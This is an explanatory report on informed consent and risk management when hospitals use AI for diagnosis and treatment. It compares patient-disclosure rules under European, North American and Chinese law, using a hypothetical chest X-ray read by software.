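# Informed consent and ethical risk management for AI in medical diagnosis and treatment

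## What a patient consents to when AI is used in care

Informed consent is a patient's voluntary agreement to care, given after a clinician has explained what matters to the decision and the patient has understood it. Hospitals and doctors now use artificial intelligence (AI), meaning software that learns patterns from large collections of data, to read scans, estimate risks, write notes and suggest treatments. The rules of consent were developed for surgery and drugs, so hospitals are unsure what they must tell patients about software. Hospitals must also prevent the software from causing harm. This work is called ethical risk management, and it includes finding the steps where harm can occur, reviewing systems, checking their output, training staff and enforcing the rules.

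In a hypothetical case, a woman has a chest X-ray because of a persistent cough. Software examines the image first and marks a small shadow on one lung. A radiologist, a doctor who specialises in reading medical images, sees the marked image, agrees, and writes a report. The woman's own doctor then tells her about the shadow, recommends a biopsy (removing a little tissue for testing), and explains the risks and the option of waiting. She signs a consent form. Nobody has told her that software was used, or whether its maker receives a copy of her image.

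### The elements of consent and the two legal standards

Informed consent has five elements: the clinician discloses the relevant facts, and the patient understands them, has the mental capacity to make the decision, makes it voluntarily (without pressure or deception), and agrees. A signature is an imperfect record of the agreement and doesn't record the other four elements.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* treats a substantial intervention in a capable adult's body or private sphere as wrong without her informed consent, even if her doctors recommend it and it would help her. In one of the entry's examples, examining a man's testicles for cancer without his consent is a serious wrong, while looking hard at a mole on his cheek from across the desk may not violate informed consent. A program that analyses an X-ray the patient has already agreed to looks more like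 the second case as far as her body is concerned, but it may still raise privacy concerns because the image may be sent elsewhere.

Courts have focused on whether the doctor made reasonable efforts to explain, because a patient's actual understanding is not a workable test of liability (Hall, 2024, *Informed Consent in the Restatement of Medical Malpractice*). Two competing standards govern how much the doctor must say. The professional standard requires her to tell the patient what a reasonable doctor would. The patient standard requires her to disclose whatever is material, meaning whatever a reasonable patient would consider significant in deciding.

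The best-known American statement of the patient standard is *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), decided by a federal appeals court in Washington. The surgeon William Spence operated on the spine of Jerry Canterbury, a nineteen-year-old with back pain, without mentioning a risk of paralysis of about one per cent. Canterbury fell from his hospital bed the next day and within hours could not move his legs. Spence testified that telling patients about the risk was poor practice because it might put them off surgery they needed. Judge Robinson rejected the idea that doctors' customs should determine what patients are told, since that would hand the patient's decision back to the profession. He wrote that a risk is material when a reasonable person in the patient's position, as the doctor knows or should know it, would probably consider the risk significant. The court ordered a new trial.

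The United Kingdom's Supreme Court took a similar approach four decades later. Nadine Montgomery, a small woman with diabetes, faced a 9–10% risk that her baby's shoulders would stick during a vaginal birth. Her obstetrician did not mention this risk because she thought the chance of grave injury very small and believed that women who heard of it would ask for a caesarean. The shoulders did stick, and oxygen deprivation left the boy with cerebral palsy. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board*, Lords Kerr and Reed (2015) required doctors to take reasonable care that patients know the material risks of a recommended treatment and any reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable patient would care about it, or if the doctor knows, or should know, that this particular patient would. Percentages alone do not determine whether a risk is material, and a doctor does not fulfil the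 duty by overwhelming the patient with technical detail or routinely demanding a signature.

Both courts let a doctor treat an unconscious patient in an emergency. They also allowed a narrow privilege to withhold information when disclosing it would seriously harm the patient, but not when the doctor only fears that the patient might choose differently.

US jurisdictions are split almost evenly between the patient standard and the professional standard, with no clear trend, according to Hall, who helped draft the American Law Institute's summary of malpractice law. The draft set out both standards and endorsed neither. Hall thinks they are converging because medical training now puts the patient's wishes first, though he admits this is partly a hope. Even under the professional standard, the draft required doctors to answer a patient's relevant questions truthfully. So if the woman with the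 cough asks whether a computer read her X-ray, an evasive answer is risky under either standard.

According to Robinson, a patient can win a lawsuit over an undisclosed risk only if the risk occurred and caused harm, and a prudent person in her position would probably have refused had she known of it. If software read a patient's scan correctly without her knowledge, she would have no claim for damages on this ground, even if she later found out and objected.

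### Three questions inside "consent to medical AI"

*Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making* (Koliou, Kourtidis and colleagues, 2026), a review of the surgical literature, distinguishes three issues that the phrase "consent to medical AI" conflates: whether the patient has validly agreed to the treatment, whether the AI's part in producing the information or recommendation is material to her decision, and whether the hospital may lawfully process her personal data.

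The woman with the shadow on her lung knew what the biopsy was, what could go wrong and what else she could do, so her agreement to it looks sound on the ordinary test. Whether the software was material is open to argument. Montanari Vergallo, Campanozzi and colleagues (2025), in *How Could Artificial Intelligence Change the Doctor–Patient Relationship?*, observe that medicine has no precedent for asking patients' permission before using a technology in diagnosis or treatment, though they still want doctors to be open about AI. The physician Ashoo (2026), in *Disclosure Without Control*, gives examples of tools that doctors have not customarily disclosed, including computer readings of heart tracings, risk calculators and alerts about drug interactions.

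The argument for treating AI differently in informed consent is largely that its reasoning is hard to explain. Giacobello (2025), in *Informed consent and bioethical advances in clinical settings*, describes AI as a third party between doctor and patient whose reasoning even its programmers often cannot reconstruct, so the doctor has no reasons to give the patient. This argument is stronger when a program gives only a probability computed from hundreds of entries in a medical record than when it marks a shadow on a scan, which a radiologist can judge for herself and show to the patient.

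In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation requires a lawful basis for processing personal data and a further condition for processing health data. The patient's consent is only one of the possible bases. A patient's signature for a biopsy therefore does not settle what a software company may do with the biopsy image, and her permission to share the image does not show that she has accepted a program's part in her diagnosis.

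Koliou and colleagues warn against treating every hidden piece of software as a separate consent issue, which can distract patients from the facts that matter. They also warn against treating generative or predictive systems as ordinary software when their output is uncertain or influences treatment.

A hospital that decides to tell patients about its use of AI must also decide whether to give notice, seek AI-specific consent, or offer a right to refuse. Notice means telling a patient that her care involves AI, without asking permission. The Texas statute that Ashoo quotes, for instance, requires providers to disclose this. AI-specific consent is her agreement to the use of AI, separate from her agreement to the treatment. A right to refuse AI entitles her to care without a given system where a reasonable alternative exists, such as a radiologist reading the X-ray unaided.

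In practice, notice, the right to refuse and voluntary consent often occur without one another. A poster in the waiting room gives notice but leaves the patient nothing to decide. A right to refuse is of little use to a patient who never learns that AI is involved. If a hospital asks for a signature but offers no other way to get the scan, the signature is closer to an acknowledgment of notice than to a voluntary choice.

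### What the system does to the decision

Programs called "AI" affect patients in very different ways, and a program's underlying technology is a poor guide to its effects. It is more useful to know what the program produces and who handles that output before it affects the patient.

| System | What it produces | Who acts on it first | An error to fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambient scribe | A draft clinical note from a recording of the consultation | The clinician, who corrects and signs the note | A wrong drug or dose in the record |
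| Image reader | A mark or label on a scan | The radiologist or other specialist | A missed tumour |
| Risk score | A probability, such as the chance of sudden deterioration | The clinician, who decides whether to step in | False reassurance about a sick patient |
| Treatment recommender | A suggested treatment or a ranked list | The clinician, who decides what to offer | A good option left off the list |
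| Patient-facing chatbot | Answers to the patient's questions | Often the patient herself | Advice to wait when she needs urgent care |
| Autonomous prescriber | A prescription | Nobody, in the individual case | An unsuitable medicine |

The image reader, the risk score and the treatment recommender are decision support, meaning they give a clinician a finding, score or suggestion, and the clinician decides. The autonomous prescriber is in a different class because its output takes effect without a clinician first approving each case. Henry's *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* mentions a pilot of autonomous prescribing in Utah. It also reports that delegates of the American Medical Association (AMA), a national body of US doctors, voted in 2026 to press for laws that would keep autonomous tools under the direction of the treating physician. A program that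 drafts prescriptions is decision support if a doctor must approve each one, but the same program becomes autonomous if the hospital drops that step.

Products can also gain functions over time. Koliou and colleagues describe an imagined tool for a patient considering bowel surgery. It begins as a plain-language leaflet that clinicians have approved. The hospital then adds a chatbot that answers questions from the leaflet, a personal estimate of complications from a separate prediction model, and finally a ranking of the treatment options. With each addition, an error can affect the patient's choice more, so their five-level scheme bases the tool's level of safeguards on the most influential function in actual use. Nobody has yet tested whether different reviewers would classify real products the same way. The rule is still sensible for a hospital whose supplier has just announced an update,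 because a tool that staff approved as a leaflet may now give advice about treatment.

Once we know what a system does, we can look for its ethical risk points, which are steps in building, using or teaching with medical AI that can harm a person's health, rights or fair treatment. The X-ray example has several. The company may have trained the program on images from a narrow group of patients, so that it performs worse on people unlike them. A radiologist who sees the mark before forming her own view may fall into automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it to be wrong. The image may go to the company without a lawful basis. A trainee who always sees the mark first may never learn to find the shadow alone. Telling the patient about the software would fix none of these problems, so consent can be only one part of managing the risk.

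### How many doctors use AI and how many patients know

In a US survey reported in the AMA's 2026 press release *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*, 81% of physicians used AI in their practices. A few months later, a Pew Research Center survey found that 16% of US adults say a doctor or other provider has ever used AI in their care (Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi, 2026, *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare*). The difference between these figures does not show how many patients had doctors who used AI without telling them.

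The 81% figure for doctors is weaker evidence of AI use than the press release suggests. According to the full report, the AMA's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), it measures "awareness or use". It combines the 72% who picked at least one use from a list of 17 with the 9% who were unsure which uses their practice offered. The press release compares the 81% with 38% in 2023, but the earlier figure counted only doctors who named a use. The matching figure for 2026 is 72%, a little under double. Much of this use has little to do with any individual patient. The most common use, at 39%, was summarising medical research and standards of care. Doctors also used AI for billing codes, charts or visit notes (28%) and for help with diagnosis (17%).

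Subtracting Pew's 16% from the AMA's 81% does not give a rate of non-disclosure, because the two surveys asked different people different questions. Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 adults in June whether, to the best of their knowledge, any provider had ever used AI as part of their own healthcare. The AMA asked doctors in January and February what AI they currently incorporate into their practice. A doctor who checks an AI summary of new research once a week counts as a user in the AMA's survey, though hundreds of her patients could truthfully answer no in Pew's. AI may also be used in the care of patients whose doctors don't report using it, since hospitals run systems that no individual doctor chose. Ashoo cites a federal figure that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI within their electronic records in 2024.

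The other answers to Pew's survey are better evidence that patients lack information. Another 37% said no provider had used AI in their care, and 46% were not sure. People with postgraduate degrees were more likely to say a provider had used it than people with a high-school education or less (25% against 11%), but the two groups were about equally likely to be unsure, so more educated people do not seem to be less unsure. Of those who knew AI had been used in their care, only 22% said they understood very or extremely well how their providers had used it.

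In the same survey, 81% of respondents said a provider should tell them if AI analyses their scans, and 56% wanted to know even when it only schedules an appointment. Notice alone would not satisfy many of them, since 53% felt they had little or no say over whether a provider uses AI in their care and 63% wanted more say.

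## Checking the law in Europe and North America

The laws on medical AI in force in Europe and North America in December 2026 mostly require notice to patients. Italy, France, Texas, California, Illinois and Alberta have adopted rules on what patients must be told, and none of them gives patients a general right to refuse AI. Consent to the AI itself is required only in narrow situations, such as recorded therapy sessions in Illinois.

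The rules differ most in what triggers them. Italy's covers AI in health care generally, one Texas statute covers diagnosis, and California's covers software-generated messages to patients. A doctor using the same hospital product may therefore have to tell the patient in one place but not in another. Ordinary informed consent law applies alongside all of these rules, so a doctor may have to disclose a material fact even if no AI statute covers that doctor.

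### Italy and France

Italy has one of the broadest duties to inform people about AI in their health care, set out in one of the shortest texts. Law 132/2025, which appeared in the Gazzetta Ufficiale as *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2025), took effect on 10 October 2025. Article 7, on health care and disability, gives the person concerned a right to be informed about the use of AI technologies. It doesn't distinguish between a program that reads scans and one that drafts notes. It also doesn't specify who must inform the person, set a deadline or a form, or make an exception for emergencies.

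Article 13 of the same law supplies some of the missing detail. It requires members of the "intellectual professions", a category of Italian civil law that includes doctors, to tell the people they serve about the AI systems they use, in language that is clear, simple and exhaustive. It is hard to be both simple and exhaustive, and Italy's national bioethics committee, the Comitato Nazionale per la Bioetica, leans towards simplicity in a published summary of its views. The committee warns that consent may come to rest more on trust than on knowledge, because not all patients can realistically learn how these systems work. It wants doctors to have discretion to fit the information to the patient and avoid overloading them.

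*Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* (Santangelo, De Angelis and colleagues, 2026), a review by Italian doctors and forensic specialists of the law as it stood in October 2026, reads Article 7 as requiring disclosure whenever a patient's care involves AI. This is the safer reading for a hospital, since telling the patient takes little effort. A hospital that would rather not tell patients has one argument in the text. Article 3(5) provides that the law creates no new obligations for AI systems beyond those in the European Union's AI Act, and the AI Act, as explained below, does not require notice for most diagnostic devices. On that reading, the right in Article 7 would add nothing to European law, but it would also have almost no effect in the field for which parliament wrote it.

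Article 7 protects patients by providing that AI only supports prevention, diagnosis and treatment, and that medical professionals always make the decision. An autonomous prescriber like the one Utah is piloting would be very hard to reconcile with that provision. The article does not require consent or let patients insist on care without AI.

Two other provisions of the law concern consent. Under Article 4, children under fourteen need a parent's consent to access AI technologies, while those aged fourteen to seventeen can consent for themselves to the related use of their data if the information is easy to find and understand. This clearly matters for a hospital chatbot that children use, but it is doubtful whether a child "accesses" AI when a radiologist runs the child's X-ray through a program. Article 8 loosens the rules for research. Public and non-profit bodies developing medical AI,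 and private companies working with them on research projects, may reuse health data stripped of direct identifiers without asking patients again, and may inform them through a general notice on a website.

Italy also has a newer decree, Legislative Decree 179/2026, in force since 23 October 2026. It adapts national law to the AI Act and brings new rules on inspections, penalties and training, according to Quotidiano Sanità's *AI. Dal 23 ottobre in vigore il nuovo decreto* (2026). The Senato della Repubblica's *Schema di decreto legislativo recante adeguamento della normativa nazionale* (2026), a draft decree with the same purpose, included a chapter on AI in education, the professions, work, health and public administration. Anyone drafting a patient notice in Italy should read the final decree's provisions on health together with Article 7.

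France legislated earlier and more narrowly. Article L.4001-3 of its Public Health Code, added by the bioethics law of August 2021, applies to health professionals who decide to use a medical device for prevention, diagnosis or care if the device processes data with an algorithm trained on a very large dataset. The professional must make sure that the patient has been told about its use and, where relevant, about the interpretation it produced.

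The French text covers fewer systems than the Italian one. It does not cover an ambient scribe that is not a medical device, or a risk calculator whose formula came from experts rather than machine learning. Where it applies, it gives the patient more than the Italian text does, because she may be entitled to hear the result as well as the fact that software was involved. The professional only has to make sure that she has been informed, so a radiographer or a hospital leaflet could inform her. The article does not specify how or exactly when to inform her, makes no exception for emergencies, and does not require consent or an alternative without AI. It also entitles the professionals involved to see the patient data the device used and its results, so that they can answer her questions.

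### The EU AI Act and diagnostic devices

The AI Act is a 2024 European Union regulation that applies directly in every member state and sets duties according to risk. Only one of its duties to inform people is both in force and likely to matter to many patients. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(1) has required the makers of AI systems that interact directly with people to design them so that those people know they are dealing with AI. The information must be clear and given no later than the first interaction. The maker can leave it out where it would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person.

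This duty covers a chatbot that answers questions about a coming operation, or a telephone agent that asks about symptoms. It does not cover the program that marked a shadow on the X-ray of the woman with the cough, because she never dealt with it. An ambient scribe is a less clear case. It listens to the patient, but it does not reply and is hard to describe as interacting with her directly. The duty falls on the maker, which the Act calls the provider. A hospital that buys a chatbot depends on the maker's design, but a hospital that builds one and runs it under its own name takes on the maker's duty.

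If a hospital uses a system that infers emotions from a face or voice, as some mental health tools do, Article 50(3) of the EU AI Act requires the hospital itself to inform the people exposed to it.

Two other provisions of the Act do not cover most diagnostic software, because they apply only to the high-risk systems listed in Annex III. Article 26(11) requires deployers, the organisations that use a system, to inform people when it makes decisions about them or helps to make them. Article 86 gives a person a right to an explanation of the system's role in a decision that significantly affects her and that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. If they applied, both would be valuable to a patient whose cancer a program had missed.

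A system can become high-risk under the AI Act by two routes. The first is Annex III, which lists sensitive uses such as hiring, policing and access to public services. The second, in Article 6(1) and Annex I, covers products that already need a safety assessment by an independent body under other European laws, including the law on medical devices. Santangelo and colleagues explain that software supplying information for diagnostic or therapeutic decisions belongs to at least class IIa of the device rules, which requires an independent assessment, so the AI Act treats it as high-risk. Software that reads chest X-rays falls under this second route and is not listed in Annex III, so Articles 26(11) and 86, as worded, do not apply to it.

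The few health care uses on the list include systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for health services, systems that price life and health insurance, and systems that triage emergency patients. A program that sorts people arriving at an emergency department by urgency would fall under Article 26(11) even if it were also a medical device. An image reader that moves suspicious scans to the top of a radiologist's queue is harder to classify. It affects who gets attention first, but it sorts images for a specialist and does not decide which patient a nurse sees next. A hospital using such a tool in an emergency department should ask the maker how it has classified the product and why.

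Classifying a system as high-risk also creates other duties, which protect patients but do not involve informing them. Makers will have to give hospitals information about how the system works and where it fails, and hospitals will have to assign competent staff to oversee it.

According to Santangelo and colleagues, a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk requirements until 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in medical devices. So even a hospital that uses an emergency triage system has no duty under Article 26(11) yet. Until August 2028, regulators assess AI medical devices under the device rules alone.

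### What data protection law adds

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies to hospitals in the EU that use software to process patient records. Two of its articles are relevant to the use of AI in care.

Article 15 gives a patient the right to ask an organisation what it does with her data. A hospital must normally respond within a month. It must confirm that it is processing her data, give her a copy, and tell her the purposes, how long it will keep the data and who receives them. The woman with the cough could use this right to find out whether the software company received her image. The right is less useful for learning that AI was involved, because she has to think of asking. The article also entitles her to meaningful information about the logic behind automated decisions, but this is certain only for decisions of the kind that Article 22 regulates.

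Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. If the decision uses health data, the organisation also needs either the person's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest, together with suitable safeguards. When the decision is based on consent or a contract, the person can also demand human intervention and contest the result.

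Article 22 of the GDPR is the closest thing in European law to a right to refuse AI, but it rarely applies to decision support. When a radiologist studies the image and writes the report, a human has made the decision. Santangelo and colleagues note that a clinician's involvement may take a system outside Article 22 if that involvement is meaningful. In a 2023 case about credit scores, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. By the same reasoning, a hospital that sends patients home whenever a risk score is low, with a nurse confirming each result in seconds, may be making automated decisions, even if its policy documents call them something else.

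### Texas

Texas has two statutes with different triggers, and a clinic may have to comply with both.

The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1188*, in force since 1 September 2025, is mainly about electronic health records. It allows practitioners to use AI for diagnostic purposes, which include recommending a diagnosis or a course of treatment from a patient's record, if they act within the scope of their licence, no other law prohibits the use, and they follow Texas Medical Board standards when reviewing any records the AI creates, which they must do. Practitioners who use AI in this way must disclose it to their patients. The statute sets no form or deadline for the disclosure, makes no exception for emergencies, and does not require the patient's agreement.

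The duty to disclose belongs to the individual practitioner who uses the technology. For an X-ray, that is the radiologist, who may never meet the patient. The doctor who does meet her may only have read the report. A radiology department can solve this by including the disclosure in the paperwork for the scan, since the statute doesn't require the radiologist to make it in person.

The other statute, House Bill 149, has been in force since 1 January 2026 as part of the Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code* (2025), and is more precise about the form of disclosure. Where an AI system is "used in relation to" a health care service or treatment, the provider must give a disclosure to the patient or the patient's representative no later than the day the service begins or, in an emergency, as soon as reasonably possible. The disclosure must be conspicuous and in plain language, may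 not use a design that manipulates the reader, and may be a link to a web page. The provider must give it even if the use of AI would be obvious, whereas the EU's Article 50 exempts makers in that case.

The scope of this duty is disputed because it applies when AI is "used in relation to" care, but the provider must tell the patient that the patient "is interacting with" an AI system. A program that reads X-rays in the background would fall under the first phrase, even though the patient never interacts with it. The Texas Medical Association's *Physicians Must Disclose AI Use Alongside Existing HIPAA Requirements, Per State Laws* describes the duty as covering care in which the patient interacts with AI. The law firm AGG's *Texas Requires Providers to Make Disclosures to Patients Related to the Use of AI in Healthcare Services* takes a broader view, that the duty potentially covers any AI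 system connected with care. Chambers' *Healthcare AI 2026* (2026), a guide to US law written by the firm Jones Walker, also describes it as a duty to disclose the use of AI in diagnosis or treatment.

The dispute matters less for diagnostic tools, because SB 1188 already requires notice about the image reader. The only open question is whether that notice must be in writing and reach the patient by the first day of care. A written notice given on or before that day satisfies both statutes. The notice should describe the use accurately, for example by telling patients that software helps the radiologist read their scans. For any tool that communicates with patients, the provider can add the statutory phrase about interaction.

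The dispute matters a good deal for ambient scribes. A scribe that only drafts the note is probably not AI "for diagnostic purposes". If it is not, the AI section of SB 1188 does not apply, and whether Texas law requires any AI notice depends on how one reads House Bill 149.

### California and Illinois

California's Assembly Bill 3030, in force since January 2025, applies to health facilities, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI (software that produces new text, sound or images) to write or speak to patients about their health. Each message must carry a disclaimer that AI generated it and clear instructions for reaching a human. The disclaimer must appear at the top of a letter or email, stay on display throughout an online chat or video, and be spoken at the beginning and end of a telephone message. Messages about appointments, bills and other clerical matters are exempt.

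The larger exemption covers any message that a licensed or certified health care provider has read and reviewed. If a program drafts a letter about test results and a nurse checks it before it goes out, no one has to tell the patient that a program wrote it. The rule is defensible, because a clinician who has checked the letter takes responsibility for it, and a disclaimer might make the patient doubt correct advice. But the statute doesn't define an adequate review. A nurse who approves forty drafts in ten minutes has arguably complied, although she may well have missed an error, and without a disclaimer her patients won't know to read more carefully.

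Assembly Bill 3030 does not cover software that helps a clinician reach a diagnosis. California has other laws on medical AI. According to Chambers, one of them has barred AI tools since January 2026 from implying that they hold a health care licence. That law does not require doctors to disclose their use of AI.

In California, the strictest rule that applies to an ambient scribe comes from older statutes on recording, so a hospital that checks only laws with "artificial intelligence" in their titles would miss it. Everyone in a confidential conversation must agree before anyone records it, and a scribe records the consultation. Chambers reports that patients have brought proposed class actions against large California health systems over this kind of recording. The guide attributes the failure more to practice in the examination room than to supplier contracts, because hospitals had written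 consent procedures that staff did not follow.

Illinois's law on AI in therapy is the clearest example of an AI-specific consent rule in North America. The Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, in force since August 2025, requires a licensed professional to conduct any therapy offered to the public in the state. A licensed therapist may not let AI make therapeutic decisions on its own, communicate with clients as a therapist would, or detect their emotions or mental states. AI may draft a treatment plan only if the therapist reviews and approves it.

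Therapists may still use AI for support work, and the Act requires no special permission for scheduling and billing. If a therapist records or transcribes a session and uses AI to help with tasks such as writing notes, she must first tell the client in writing that she will use AI and for what purpose, and the client must agree. The agreement must be explicit, specific and in writing, on paper or electronically, and the client must be able to withdraw it. Accepting general terms of use does not count. In effect, clients who refuse keep AI out of their recorded sessions, though the Act does not oblige therapists to continue treating them. The Act does not cover religious counselling, peer support, or self-help material that does not claim to be therapy.

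### Other states and the federal government

The United States has no general federal duty to tell patients about AI. According to Chambers, federal agencies regulate medical AI through existing laws on devices, privacy and consumer protection, and a hospital can comply with those laws without mentioning AI to anyone. The Food and Drug Administration decides whether a company may sell a device. The federal health privacy law, HIPAA, lets a hospital share patient data with a software supplier under a suitable contract. A federal anti-discrimination rule requires hospitals to look for and reduce bias in the tools that support decisions about care, but it does not require them to inform the patient.

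State laws fill part of the gap. According to an AMA count that Chambers cites, fourteen states enacted laws on health AI in 2025, and legislators introduced dozens of bills on clinical AI in about two dozen states in 2026. The main change the guide reports for 2026 is that Colorado replaced its broad AI Act with a narrower statute centred on disclosure. The new statute takes effect on 1 January 2027, so in December 2026 Colorado providers have no duty under it yet but only weeks to prepare.

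A presidential order of 11 December 2025 was intended to limit state regulation of AI. It created a task force in the Department of Justice to challenge state laws and attached conditions to some federal funding. According to Chambers, the order does not by itself cancel any state law, and the statutes remain enforceable while the courts consider the constitutional arguments.

### Alberta

In Canada, the most direct statement comes from a professional regulator, the College of Physicians and Surgeons of Alberta (CPSA), which licenses the province's doctors and sets their standards of practice. CPSA's *When using AI, what does a physician or physician assistant need to tell patients* (2026), a short answer to a frequent question published on 21 May, states that physicians and physician assistants must tell patients when they use AI, including an AI scribe. They must also explain in plain language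 what the AI does and its benefits, risks and limitations, and obtain "meaningful consent where appropriate".

The Alberta regulator's guidance is not a statute, but a doctor who ignores a "must" in it takes a professional risk. The guidance requires more than the Texas or Italian legislation. A Texas doctor can comply with SB 1188 by telling a patient that she uses AI, whereas an Alberta doctor also has to explain what could go wrong. To do that, she has to know the system's limitations, and some doctors will have to ask the supplier or the hospital about them.

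The guidance is less helpful on consent because it doesn't explain when consent is appropriate, set a deadline or include an emergency exception. A doctor can reasonably start from ordinary consent law and ask for consent when the AI adds a risk or a use of data, such as recording the visit, that the patient hasn't already accepted. This is an inference, and a cautious clinic might ask more often.

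### The rules side by side

| Rule | Who must act | What it covers | When and how | Exceptions | What the patient gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, Law 132/2025, Article 7 | Not named | AI in health care generally | No time set; Article 13 requires clear, simple, exhaustive language | None stated | Notice |
| France, Article L.4001-3 | The professional who decides to use the device | Medical devices that learned from very large datasets | No form or time set | None stated | Notice and, where relevant, the result |
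| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | The maker | Systems that interact directly with people | Clearly, by the first interaction | Where the use of AI is obvious | Notice |
| EU AI Act, Article 26(11), from December 2027 | The deployer | High-risk systems in Annex III, such as emergency triage | No form set | Most diagnostic devices fall outside | Notice |
| GDPR, Article 15 | The organisation responsible for the data | Any use of personal data | On request, normally within a month | Narrow | Access to data and information |
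| GDPR, Article 22 | The organisation responsible for the data | Significant decisions made solely by automated means | Before the decision | Health data: explicit consent, or a law in the public interest | Protection from a fully automated decision |
| Texas, SB 1188 | The practitioner | AI for diagnosis or treatment recommendations | No form or time set | None stated | Notice |
| Texas, HB 149 | The provider of care | AI "used in relation to" care; scope disputed | In plain writing by the first day of care; a link is enough | Emergencies: as soon as reasonably possible | Notice |
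| California, AB 3030 | The facility, clinic or practice | AI-generated messages about a patient's health | In the message, with a way to reach a human | Messages a licensed provider has reviewed; clerical messages | Notice |
| Illinois, therapy act | The therapist | AI support for recorded or transcribed sessions | In writing, beforehand | Scheduling, billing and similar tasks | AI-specific consent |
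| Alberta, college guidance | The physician or physician assistant | Any AI, scribes included | In plain language; no time set | None stated | Notice with an explanation; consent "where appropriate" |

### One chest scan in four places

Suppose the woman with the cough has her X-ray, read first by software and then by a radiologist, in each of four places.

In Italy the patient has a right to know that software was involved. The law doesn't name who must tell her, so the hospital should decide. The simplest way is to add a sentence to the information she receives before the scan. She has no statutory right to a reading without AI. Article 50 of the AI Act does not apply because she never interacted with the program, and Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply because the radiologist made the decision. She can ask where her image went under Article 15 of the GDPR.

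In Texas, SB 1188 requires the radiologist to tell the patient that AI is being used. If House Bill 149 also applies, the patient must receive this notice in writing by the day of the scan. A link on the appointment form would be enough. Nobody has to ask for her agreement or explain how often the software is wrong.

California's Assembly Bill 3030 does not require anyone to tell the patient about the software, because it only produced a mark for a radiologist and sent her nothing. If the clinic uses generative AI to turn the radiologist's report into a letter for her, the letter needs a disclaimer unless her doctor reads and reviews it before it goes out.

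In Alberta, her physician must tell her that AI helped to read the scan and explain what it did and its benefits, risks and limitations. For instance, she would learn that the program can miss small tumours and that a radiologist also examined the image. She must sign for the AI only if consent is "appropriate", and many doctors would probably judge that it is not, since the program adds no procedure and a specialist has checked the result.

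If the software is instead an ambient scribe that records her appointment to discuss the biopsy, California becomes the strictest of the four, because the doctor needs her agreement to the recording. Alberta still requires the same explanation, and Italy the same notice. In Texas, SB 1188 probably no longer applies, and whether the doctor must mention the AI depends on the scope of House Bill 149, which is unsettled.

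If the hospital removed the radiologist and let the program issue results on its own, Italy would forbid the arrangement instead of requiring a sentence of notice, because Article 7 reserves the decision to doctors. Article 22 of the GDPR would also apply if the result alone determined the patient's care. The permission in Texas's SB 1188 covers licensed practitioners who use AI and review the records it creates, so a service without one could not rely on it. California's disclaimer requirement would apply if generative AI wrote the result and sent it to the patient unreviewed. Alberta's guidance covers physicians and physician assistants who use AI, but does not specifically address a service that involves neither.

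## Checking the law in China and elsewhere in Asia

The Asian texts that deal most directly with telling patients about AI are mostly not binding. A draft Chinese guide says patients should be told how far AI is involved in their care and be allowed to refuse it. No law described above for Europe or North America does this in general terms. Taiwan's health ministry advises hospitals to inform patients and their families about generative AI, but neither text creates a legal duty. The binding statutes either predate the spread of medical AI, like China's Civil Code, or regulate AI in general, like the new laws of Vietnam and South Korea, so working out what a doctor must tell a patient takes some interpretation.

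### China's existing duty to inform

Chinese doctors already have a statutory duty to explain care to their patients, under Article 1219 of the 2020 Civil Code. Zhang (2026), in *The legal dilemma of medical artificial intelligence in China*, divides this duty into a general and a special duty. Under the general duty, the doctor must explain the patient's condition and the medical measures, but does not need explicit consent. Under the special duty, which applies to surgery, "special examinations" and "special treatments", the doctor must also explain the risks and alternatives, and the patient must explicitly agree. If explaining this to the patient is impossible or inappropriate, the doctor must explain it to close relatives and get their agreement instead.

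Under the health regulations, an examination or treatment counts as special if it carries some risk of a bad outcome, is dangerous for the patient because of their constitution or critical condition, is experimental, or may cost the patient a lot of money.

According to Zhang, a doctor's explanation is judged by whether the patient received the information that mattered to her decision. This is close to the patient standard in *Montgomery*. In one older case, a patient's left eyelid drooped after a hospital removed a fatty lump in 1999. The treatment was appropriate, but the court held the hospital liable because it had not clearly warned that the operation could rupture the muscle that lifts the eyelid. The patient had lost the chance to decide whether to have the operation.

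The dispute about AI arises because Article 1219 doesn't mention the tools a doctor uses. On a narrow reading, software that marks a shadow on an X-ray is part of how the doctor reached her diagnosis, not part of the patient's condition or a measure taken on the patient. She therefore need not disclose it, just as she need not mention a textbook she consulted. An ordinary X-ray read with approved software would not usually meet any of the four criteria for a special examination either. But if the software is experimental or the hospital charges a large extra fee for it, the existing rules require the patient's explicit consent.

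Zhang favours a broader reading, under which a doctor must explain, when a program has made a recommendation, what it was based on and why she followed or rejected it. In the China chapter of the Chambers guide, the law firm Fangda Partners also advises medical institutions to tell patients about the nature, function and risks of AI assistance and to obtain "necessary consent" before treatment. But that advice appears in a passage on data protection, and the firm notes in the same chapter that China has no unified law on AI in health care. The advice is therefore weak evidence that the Civil Code already requires this much, though it is sensible for a cautious hospital to follow it.

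Zhang acknowledges that the broad reading also has a practical difficulty. Doctors who can't explain a program's result and fear being sued may recite every technical detail and possible risk, and the patient may then misunderstand so much that her consent is invalid.

China sorts medical devices into three classes by risk, and the class determines how closely regulators control the product. A surgical robot would probably be in the highest class, Zhang notes, but the classification doesn't establish whether the surgeon should tell the patient what the robot does or how its risks differ from those of ordinary surgery.

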